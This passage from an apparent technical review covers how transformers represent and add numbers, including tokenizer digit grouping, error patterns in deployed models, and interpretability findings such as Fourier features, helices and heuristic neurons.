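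When every sum fits in one token and stays below 1,000, no sum wraps around. The model could place the numbers on a circle, but it could also place them along a line or memorize the sums.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from random weights on both kinds of sum. They used two optimizers (methods for adjusting the weights), Muon and AdamW, with two seeds each. On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, all the models learned to add almost perfectly. Their number vectors had the same spikes under both optimizers, and probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

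On sums that fit in one token, the results depended on the optimizer and the seed. With Muon, the spikes appeared at periods unrelated to the decimal system. With AdamW, one model suddenly began to solve new sums long after training started, and the other never did. Probes for remainders stayed near chance throughout. Baeumel and colleagues used the same sums, and their models with whole numbers on both sides were also unreliable. Probes for digits arranged in a circle failed in those models too.

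The long and short sums differ in more than their tokens. Only about 500,000 sums have totals below 1,000, and the models went through them roughly 1,000 times, whereas the longer sums were far more varied. A follow-up on six-digit sums is a more direct comparison. The model learned the spikes and the remainders with three-digit tokens, but learned neither with a vocabulary that gave most six-digit numbers their own token. However, such a vocabulary needs up to a million number tokens, and each appears much less often in training. Training on single-token sums that wrap around at 1,000 would test the explanation better, because it would restore the wrapping without changing the vocabulary.

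The base of the number system also matters. When models were trained on six-digit sums in base 10, probes could perfectly read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could read the remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than guessing.

Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainder when divided by 10 is equivalent to its pair of remainders for 2 and 5, which a model can calculate separately. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5. Remainders for 15 split the same way, into remainders for 3 and 5, but remainders for 16 don't, because its only prime factor is 2.

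This explanation is incomplete. Earlier transformers learned to add modulo 113 by arranging the numbers in circles, even though 113 is prime and so cannot be split either. In base 16, whether a sum is odd or even still depends only on whether the two numbers being added are odd or even, so the model could have learned at least that.

Some evidence suggests that good number vectors make addition easier to learn. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their text-trained models on six-digit and nine-digit sums, and the one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on text with random numbers. However, randomizing the numbers had removed much more than remainders. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that models trained from scratch were less accurate at addition than pretrained ones, but giving them just the pretrained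 number vectors fixed this.

### Building the structure into one token

Instead of hoping that a model will learn this structure, a designer can build it into the encoding. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, turn any number into a single token by placing it on several circles at once. For a number $x$ and a period $T$, the encoding contains the pair

$$\phi(x, T) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right],$$

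with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, plus smaller ones for decimal places. For 653, the three circles hold 3, 53 and 653. To write a number, the model outputs a pair for each digit, and a fixed procedure picks the closest digit.

The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 653 + 49, the angles on the circle for 10 are 0.3 and 0.9 of a turn, which add up to 1.2 turns, the same angle as 0.2. On the circle for 100, 0.53 and 0.49 give 0.02, and on the circle for 1,000, 0.653 and 0.049 give 0.702. The first decimals of these results, 2, 0 and 7, are the units, tens and hundreds digits of 702. Each circle works independently, so the model doesn't have to pass carries between columns, but its angles must be precise enough to tell neighbouring digits apart.

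Zhou and colleagues report that a model with 38 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 100% on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication. It reached 99% on six-digit decimal addition with 1/64 of the data that models with ordinary tokens needed.

A network can't multiply two numbers just by adding their angles. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that it has to recover the digits from the circles, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back into angles. In their tests, FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. This need not contradict FoNE's perfect scores, because the FoNE paper's multiplication tests used whole numbers of three or four digits, while Kreitner, Hager and colleagues used numbers with up to 15 significant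 digits.

BitTokens represents each number in the standard 64-bit format that computers use for decimal numbers. One bit gives the sign, 11 give the scale and 52 give the digits in binary. The number 653 is 1010001101 in binary, which the format stores as 1.010001101 × 2⁹. Each bit becomes one component of the token's vector, and a second set of bits holds the reciprocal (1/653) to make division easier. The model predicts all the bits of its answer at once, and training scores each bit separately.

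Small language models with BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparing, sorting, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers. They did less well at calculating averages, and models with single-digit or three-digit tokens beat them on that task. Kreitner and colleagues attribute that advantage to the extra forward passes a model gets when it writes a number as several tokens. Single-digit tokens also consistently beat three-digit ones in their main comparison, but made the texts longer.

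These results help explain why whole-number output was so hard in Baeumel and colleagues' experiments. Producing a complete number in one pass can't be the whole problem, because FoNE and BitTokens also do this. However, they predict the number's digits or bits separately instead of choosing among unrelated labels.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of the circuits inside a model trained with FoNE or BitTokens. Kreitner and colleagues describe binary methods that their models could learn, such as adding the exponents and multiplying the remaining digits, but they don't test whether the models use them.

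The closest work is *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, a theoretical paper by Hwang, Bae and Lee about a related encoding. The encoding gives each number one circle per prime, and adding to the number rotates every circle. They prove that a linear layer that preserves these rotations must process each prime's circle separately. This would make the layer's weights easy to read, but the proof does not show that ordinary training would produce such a layer.

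## Errors that follow token boundaries in pretrained language models

Developers choose a language model's tokenizer before pretraining, mostly with ordinary text in mind. Models then have to do arithmetic on the groups of digits the tokenizer produces, and some of their mistakes fall exactly at the boundaries between groups.

### How deployed tokenizers split numbers

Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token. Frequent numbers end up with their own token, while others stay in pieces. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which numbers get their own token in GPT-3, where 710 might have one and 711 might not. Numbers of the same length could also split in different places. Fu and colleagues report that 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999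 have a single token in GPT-2.

Later tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama give every digit its own token. So do the Qwen models, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), and Gemma 2, according to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

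For Claude, researchers have to infer the rule from the token counts that Anthropic's interface reports. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that the count for Claude Opus 4.1 rises by one for every three digits, and Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, also inferred three-digit groups for Claude models in September 2026. A simple count doesn't show which end the grouping starts from, because 1234567 takes three tokens either way:

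- From the left: 123|456|7
- From the right: 1|234|567

Grouping digits from the right puts the boundaries where people put commas, so the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units. Grouping from the left puts any leftover digits in the last token, so the place value of every earlier token depends on the number's length. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in 123|456|7 but for 45,600 in 123|456|78. As *IGC* (2025) points out for Llama 3.1, a model therefore needs the number's length to find the token with the hundreds digit.

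Left grouping can misalign any numbers of different lengths, but it does most harm when the answer is longer than both of the numbers being added. Singh and Strouse give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

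On the right, each answer token is the sum of the two tokens above it, as in 302 + 529 = 831. On the left, 830 + 352 plus a carry is 1,183, which doesn't fit in one token. The model has to write 118 first and start the next token with the 3, so every later answer token mixes digits from two operand columns.

### Regrouping the digits with commas

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse changed how digits were grouped into tokens by adding commas to the numbers. No token in these models contains both a digit and a comma, so the tokenizer has to split 8,302,080 at the commas.

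Writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. The test used the March 2023 versions of both models and 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places for GPT-3.5. Numbers like 8#302#080 are rare in ordinary text, so familiarity with commas in large numbers probably doesn't explain why they help. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more forward passes. To test whether this explains the gain, Singh and Strouse put separators at the left-grouped boundaries, as in 830,208,0, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change restored the accuracy. These separators often made it worse, and GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" such numbers by adding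 zeros at the end, so the spaces around the signs are a cleaner test of the extra tokens.

The pattern of errors also suggests that the digit grouping causes them. On a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 made only 25 mistakes when digits were grouped from the right. When they were grouped from the left, it made 56 mistakes in the 900 sums whose answer was as long as one of the operands. In the other 400, where the answer was longer than both operands, it got 8.25% right. Apart from two unusable answers, every wrong answer in this group had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

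The fourth digit is the 3 in 118|315|36, which belongs to the first column but falls in the second token. That would explain why the errors occur there, but Singh and Strouse couldn't check because they had no access to the model's internal vectors. They take the regular pattern of errors as a sign that the model follows some systematic but flawed procedure. The number of carries made no clear difference.

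Of the 81 other mistakes, 77 involved a digit that was off by one, and in 75 of these the digit was the last in its token. A carry from the next token is added to that digit, so these errors look like a failure of lookahead, similar to the one described earlier for Llama-3-8B.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits. When prompt examples showed it how to rewrite the addition problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The model could evidently convert between the groupings, but did so only when it wrote out the regrouped numbers.

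The effect was just as strong in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are less affected by left grouping, but this relies on their assumption that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested six models available in 2025 on much longer sums. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length and asked the models for just the answer. Every model's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits.

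The researchers then checked how many of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. The first is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. For operands $A$ and $B$ and a shift of $s$ digits, the misaligned sum is

$$A \cdot 10^{\max(0,s)} + B \cdot 10^{\max(0,-s)}.$$

With $A = 555555$, $B = 123456$ and $s = 1$, this is 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match such a sum for some shift of up to 10 digits in either direction. The rule ignores the later digits because models tend to make further mistakes as they go. A random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time. However, for the largest shifts, the misaligned sum starts with digits copied from one operand, so an answer that begins by copying an operand can also count. (The researchers exclude answers that copy the whole operand.)

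The second pattern is a close carry error, where the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10, including any carry into that column. An answer counts as a close carry error if its leftmost wrong digit is one too high and the column to the right totals 9, or if that digit is one too low and the column to the right totals 10. For example, 246 + 155 is 401 and the tens column totals 10, so an answer that starts with 3 is a close carry error. If wrong digits were random, only about 2% would fit this rule.

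These two patterns account for most of the errors in all six models:

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 (inferred) | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Shifts in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 (inferred) | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 (inferred) | 60.4% | 1 digit |
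| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments.

The misalignments follow token boundaries. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was divisible by three, so that no operand had a shorter token at the end. The misalignment rate also rose and fell with a period of three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models with single-digit tokens.

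In all five models with a most common shift, that shift is the width of one full token. Both operands always had the same length, so left grouping can't have misaligned their token boundaries. The models seem to have paired a token with one next to its correct match. Small models trained without index hints made the same kind of mistake. Left grouping could still have caused errors when the answer was one digit longer than the operands, as it is in about 60% of such sums. Analysing these sums separately would show whether the newer models share GPT-3.5's weakness.

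Models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may make alignment easier, and a 60-digit number takes only 20 tokens in groups of three. But Gemini and GPT-5 also differ in training data, size and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Adding commas or lengthening the numbers by one digit gives stronger evidence because the model stays the same.

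For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each one wrong with the same probability $p$, regardless of what happened in other columns. A sum with $n$ close carries then comes out right with probability

$$(1-p)^n,$$

and the chance of getting exactly $i$ close carries right before the first error is $p(1-p)^i$. If $p$ is 1%, a sum with 15 close carries has an 86% chance of being right.

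The researchers tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They set $p$ to match each model's error rate on these sums, so the main test was the position of the first error. The prediction fitted Gemma 3 27B well. Several other models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry, which is consistent with their higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

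Neither the rule nor the model of independent errors explains why close carries go wrong. In slightly more than half of close carries, the column's own digits total 9, so the carry out depends on columns further right. In the rest, the digits total 8 with a carry coming in or 10 without one, and no other column affects the carry out. A model that looks only one column ahead would tend to get the first kind wrong but not the second, so counting errors separately for each kind would test whether limited lookahead is the cause.

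### Newer models, written reasoning and code

These error shares describe models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for models released in 2026. The closest test is in *Sketchpad*, where Mohsenvand (2026) gave 20 sums at each of five lengths to GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right. They got 18, 19 and 18 of the 300-digit sums right, and 19, 17 and 9 of the 1,000-digit sums, respectively.

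This is a clear improvement on the 2025 results, but the models haven't necessarily become better at adding without writing out the steps. Mohsenvand set reasoning to high and let each model write up to 32,768 tokens, whereas Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer. There were also so few sums that a perfect score at 100 digits is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors came from running out of tokens. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single wrong digit could be a carrying or copying slip, while hundreds suggest that the model dropped or shifted some digits. Mohsenvand did not classify the errors, however.

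*Numeracy in Large Language Models* compares Gemini 3 at minimal and high reasoning, with the same tokenizer. On a mix of number tasks, high reasoning raised exact match from 63.4% to 85.0% on longer inputs but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on shorter ones. High reasoning also used about 21 times as many tokens. The tasks include much more than addition, so the gain on longer inputs may have little to do with token boundaries.

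In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, usually by writing a short Python program. It still made mistakes when it didn't run code or when it copied the result incorrectly.

In Mohsenvand's own system, a program lines the numbers up in columns and a small vision-language model does the adding. The program shows the model a picture of one column at a time, with its carry and two digits. Only 242 such pictures are possible, and the fine-tuned model gets all of them right, so its sums are correct at any length as long as the program works. The system solved all 100 test sums, while the original model solved none. The fine-tuned model never reads a multi-digit number as text, so the tokenizer's grouping of digits doesn't affect its sums.

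### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to group digits from the right. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a family of released language models that do this, the largest with 400 billion parameters. They based the choice on Singh and Strouse's results, but those came from adding commas to numbers given to models trained with left grouping, not from training models with right grouping from the start.

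Grouping digits from the right is slightly harder to implement, because the tokenizer has to find the length of a number before making the first cut. The first version for Trinity took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits. The replacement processes at most 510 digits at a time, cuts one or two off the front when the count isn't a multiple of three, and divides the rest into threes.

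*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, April 2026) proposes grouping digits from the right and also labeling each group's size. The number 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567, with m for millions and k for thousands. This works much like index hints, with one hint for every three digits. The suffix can be a separate token or part of the number token, in which case 234k is a single vocabulary entry.

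Chetverina has not yet tested the scheme. She cites a related format that puts the digit count before each number and improves accuracy on short sums, but it doesn't mark individual groups. Combined tokens such as 234k and 234m would start out unrelated, so a model would have to learn that they contain the same digits. The scheme's five suffixes also cover only numbers of up to 18 digits. Combined tokens for 100-digit numbers would need 33 suffixes and about 33,000 tokens, and training would have to include enough long numbers for the model to learn the rarest tokens.

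Single-digit tokens avoid uneven groups but can require up to three times as many tokens per number. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic than other tokenizations, and Kreitner and colleagues found the same in small models. However, Singh and Strouse suspect that three-digit tokens might help with longer numbers, because a carry crosses fewer token boundaries.

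Singh and Strouse propose settling the question for large models by training the same network on the same data with different number tokenizers. This comparison still requires choosing what to hold equal. Three-digit tokens encode the same text in fewer tokens, so if both models train on equally many tokens, the three-digit model trains on more numbers. If both train on the same text, the single-digit model gets more computation.

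## What is found inside pretrained models with different number tokens

Some tokenizers encode 147 as a single token, which doesn't show that the number contains a 1, a 4 and a 7, while others give each digit its own token. Researchers have looked inside pretrained models of both kinds, mostly on short sums such as 147 + 128 = 275. Llama 3, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2-XL use one token for each of these numbers, while Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 use three.

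### A circle for each decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, began with the addition errors of Llama 3 8B. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit, often not the last. If the correct answer was 833, for example, Llama was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that stored numbers as slightly noisy quantities should favor the closer answers.

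A separate probe was trained for each digit to find out how the model stores numbers. The probe maps an internal vector to a point on a circle, and the angle of the point gives the digit. For 147 in base 10, the points should lie at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 of a turn.

After training on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, the base-10 probes recovered every digit for 91% of 200 other numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Most other bases gave 20% or less, although base 5 did better. Probes that placed the whole number on one circle were correct less than 1% of the time. So the two models end up with much the same representation, even though they split numbers into different tokens. Mistral has to assemble this representation at the last digit, where the probes read it, and information about the earlier digits takes a few layers to reach that position.

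Levy and Geva then changed Llama's internal representations of digits. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. For the tens digit, this would turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact predicted number 15% of the time for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and about half the answers were close to it. Swapping in a random number would succeed only 0.1% of the time, so the circles influence the answer, but the model must also get information about the number from elsewhere.

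### Size and remainders

The circles describe how a model stores a number but not how it adds two numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* studied addition in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They then converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for every possible answer.

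Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the right answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the answer was even. For 147 + 128, the size signal from the first group would raise the scores of numbers around 275. Among the remainder signals from the second group, a wave with period 2 would raise the scores of odd numbers, one with period 5 would raise multiples of 5, and one with period 10 would raise numbers ending in 5. Only 275 is near the peak of all these signals. The size signal can be rough because the remainders separate 275 from its neighbours.

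A spike in a Fourier plot does not prove that a model can use the remainder, as Fu and colleagues showed, so the filtering experiments in this study matter more than its plots. The researchers removed either the slow waves, which carry size, or the fast waves, which carry remainders, from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table shows the accuracy that remained, in per cent:

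| Filtered layers | Without slow waves | Without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the fast waves from attention caused errors of less than 6. The paper concludes that MLPs mainly estimate size and attention mainly computes remainders. But removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs must help compute remainders too.

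The evidence from models without fine-tuning is weaker. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J and Phi-2 produced similar waves in their layers, and 93% and 73% of their errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. Every error by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was also a multiple of 10, which the researchers take as a hint that these models use Fourier features. But such an error shows only that the units digit is right. A model that added column by column and missed a carry into the tens would make the same kind of error, and Levy and Geva read such errors as a sign that models represent digits separately.

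### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and remainders in one shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a linear combination of

$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

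There are nine terms, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, and the paper also uses "helix" for this shape with four circles.

They tested the fit with activation patching. In a sum with the wrong first number, they replaced that number's vector with the helix fitted to the right one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, the score rose by 7.2 with the helix, 8.3 with the complete original vector and 3.1 with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. The helix's nine terms therefore keep most of the information used for addition. But for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, the helix did worse than a same-size, general-purpose summary of the vectors, so the vectors probably contain more than a helix.

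The proposed method of addition is the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers found in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J it has these steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the answer.

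The study added only numbers below 100, and GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. If the same method applied to them, 147 + 128 would add 0.7 and 0.8 of a turn on the circle for 10. The total of 1.5 is the same angle as 0.5, so the last digit is 5. On the circle for 100, 0.47 and 0.28 add up to 0.75, so the answer ends in 75. The line would then have to distinguish 275 from 175 and 375. As in FoNE, this needs no separate carry step.

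The middle step is also the least certain. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, as in

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y.$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something like this. They show that the MLPs take in both helices and output a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation in between. The sum helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, although Llama was the most accurate, with 98% of sums right compared with 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia.

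### A bag of heuristics

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each responds to some pattern in its input vector and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines these neurons one at a time in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, without fine-tuning the models.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" used activation patching to find the circuit for the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance when the activations of all other components were replaced with their averages. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation.

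Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active whenever the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to one of the two numbers in the problem and pass information on to later layers. For 147 + 128, one neuron could respond to results between 270 and 280, another to odd results and a third to multiples of 5. Each would raise the scores of several numbers, and 275 would score highest because it is the only number that fits all three patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and argue that it is neither memorization nor a single coherent algorithm.

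A program assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match when the heuristic predicted more than 60% of the sums that a neuron responded to. Many of the labels are therefore approximate.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) asked whether models use the same neurons when a problem appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. They tested three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, then looked for neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

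The overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer and smaller further down the ranking. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, performance was almost fully preserved when a few hundred shared neurons per layer were kept and the other neurons in the late MLPs were replaced with averages. Attention and the earlier layers were left intact, so these results cover only the last part of the calculation.

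Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different states of one circuit, not from different circuits. The experiment can't fully establish this, because the copied activity may already contain the finished answer. The activity comes from layer 16 onwards, and in the 8-billion-parameter model a probe can read the answer from layer 19. The failed run may have gone wrong much earlier, for example when attention retrieved the numbers from a word problem.

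The three formats probably share neurons, but what each shared neuron responds to depends partly on the format. In the largest model, only 54% of the shared neurons for addition fell into the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the types in any two formats.

### A group of neurons for each digit

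*Modular Arithmetic* sorts neurons by the digit they help to produce. Its main experiments used OLMo 2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, all with multi-digit tokens. The researchers ran each model on 1,000 three-digit additions without carries. For each digit position, they grouped the additions by the pair of digits in that position, so all additions with 7 + 1 in the units place formed one group.

They then gave every neuron a Fisher score, which measures how well its activity separates the groups. In its usual form, with $n_k$ sums in group $k$, group mean $\mu_k$, group variance $\sigma_k^2$ and overall mean $\mu$, the score is

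$$F = \frac{\sum_k n_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sum_k n_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

A neuron with a high score for the units digit responds similarly to all sums with 7 + 1 in the units and differently to other sums. The researchers put neurons that scored above a threshold in the units group, and built the tens and hundreds groups the same way.

To test a group, they replaced its activity during one sum with its activity during another. If the original sum is 347 + 231 = 578 and the units group comes from 261 + 512 = 773, the model should answer 573. The table shows how often, in per cent, a swap during addition changed the answer to exactly the predicted number:

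| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These results use the best of seven thresholds, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B on average. Each swap still mostly affected its own digit, although replacing so much of a network could easily have disrupted the whole answer. The effects on other digits were fairly small. For instance, swapping Llama 3 8B's units group raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, and raised it by 11 points for an answer in which both the units and the tens changed.

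This account does not explain the carry in 147 + 128 = 275. The hundreds group would produce 1 + 1 = 2, the tens group 4 + 2 = 6 and the units group the 5 of 15, which makes 265. To test whether the units group also holds the carry, the researchers swapped in a units group from a sum with a carry. With 578 as the original answer and 347 + 415 = 762 as the source, the result should be 572 if the group holds only the digit and 582 if it also holds the carry. The swap raised the probability of answers like 572 by far the most. The carry therefore seems to be handled separately, but the researchers did not find the neurons responsible.

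### One signal under several names

Several of these descriptions overlap. A number's last digit determines its remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, so a units circle, waves with those periods, neurons for odd results and a units group could all describe the same signal. A neuron for results from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9. *Modular Arithmetic* reports such a neuron in the hundreds group and a neuron for even results in the units group, though only from inspecting individual examples.

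The digit circles and the helix may also be more similar than they appear. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves describe decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. On the circle with period 100, 147 lies at 0.47 of a turn. If a probe rotates the circle back by 0.045 of a turn, the numbers 140 to 149 land between 0.355 and 0.445, which all round to 0.4, the position for a tens digit of 4. Levy and Geva's tens probe could therefore succeed even if the model has no separate circle for the tens digit. Their intervention doesn't show whether it has one, because half a turn on the period-100 circle takes 75 to 25, just as adding 5 to the tens digit does. A small rotation would be a better test. Rotating 147 by 0.03 of a turn should produce 150 on the period-100 circle, but should leave the tens digit at 4 on a circle with one point per tens digit.

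The extra waves could explain some of the failed interventions. Adding 5 to the units digit turns an odd number into an even one, but the wave with period 2 would still indicate an odd number. This mismatch can't be the main reason for the failures, because changing the tens digit doesn't affect whether a number is odd, and interventions on the tens digit worked no more often.

### Where the accounts conflict

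The studies disagree about what attention does. The GPT-2-XL study attributes the computation of remainders mostly to attention, while both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark find that attention mainly moves numbers to the last position and MLPs do the arithmetic. Results from GPT-J could reconcile these findings. Of its 20 most important heads, five in the later layers pass a sum that the MLPs have already computed to the output. Filtering the fast waves out of such heads would cause errors in the last digit even though the heads did not compute it. Nikankin and colleagues also object that fine-tuning may have changed GPT-2-XL.

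The dispute between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is partly about how much each account explains. A neuron can detect that a sum lies between 250 and 300 by adding rough estimates of the two numbers. To detect that a sum is a multiple of 5, it has to combine the two numbers' remainders, and the bag of heuristics doesn't explain how. The Clock algorithm offers an explanation, but the paper that proposed it could not isolate this step. The remaining difference is whether the late neurons all read one shared representation of the sum or contribute independently. In GPT-J, some MLPs build the helix and others read it, which favours a shared representation in that model.

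The findings conflict most sharply over carries. Suppose a model combines a size estimate with remainders, and a swap changes only the last digit of 578 to a 2. The model should then prefer 582 to 572, because 582 is closer to 578. Across random sums of the type in the carry test, the closer number would have the raised tens digit about half the time. But the model clearly favored answers that left the tens digit unchanged, which suggests that it handles digits separately more than that it combines size and remainders. The models may simply differ, since the carry test used Llama 3 8B, and the helix for the sum had the least effect in its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B.

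Circuit size also differs, from 1.5% of the neurons in a layer to about 60%. Much of this gap comes from the selection methods. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer, while a Fisher score only measures how much a neuron's activity varies with the digits. Many neurons may vary this way but have little influence on the answer.

### What depends on the tokens

The way a model stores the numbers it reads seems to depend little on its tokens, since Levy and Geva found the same circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The tokens have much more effect on what the model prepares before it writes an answer. Baeumel and colleagues probed models that were about to begin a three-digit answer. In Llama 3, which was about to write the answer as one token, they could read all three digits. In Mistral and Gemma, they could read the hundreds digit well, the tens digit less well,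 and the units digit hardly at all.

*Modular Arithmetic* found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B, the only model with single-digit tokens in that study. At the equals sign, the hundreds group contained 70–90% of the neurons in each of the later MLPs. The tens group was large in layers 28–31 and then shrank drastically, and there was no units group. The researchers suggest that the tens group checks for a carry into the hundreds, which would match the one-column lookahead they had proposed for such models. If so, for 147 + 128, Gemma would compute 1 + 1 = 2, check that 4 + 2 is too small to produce a carry, and leave the units for later.

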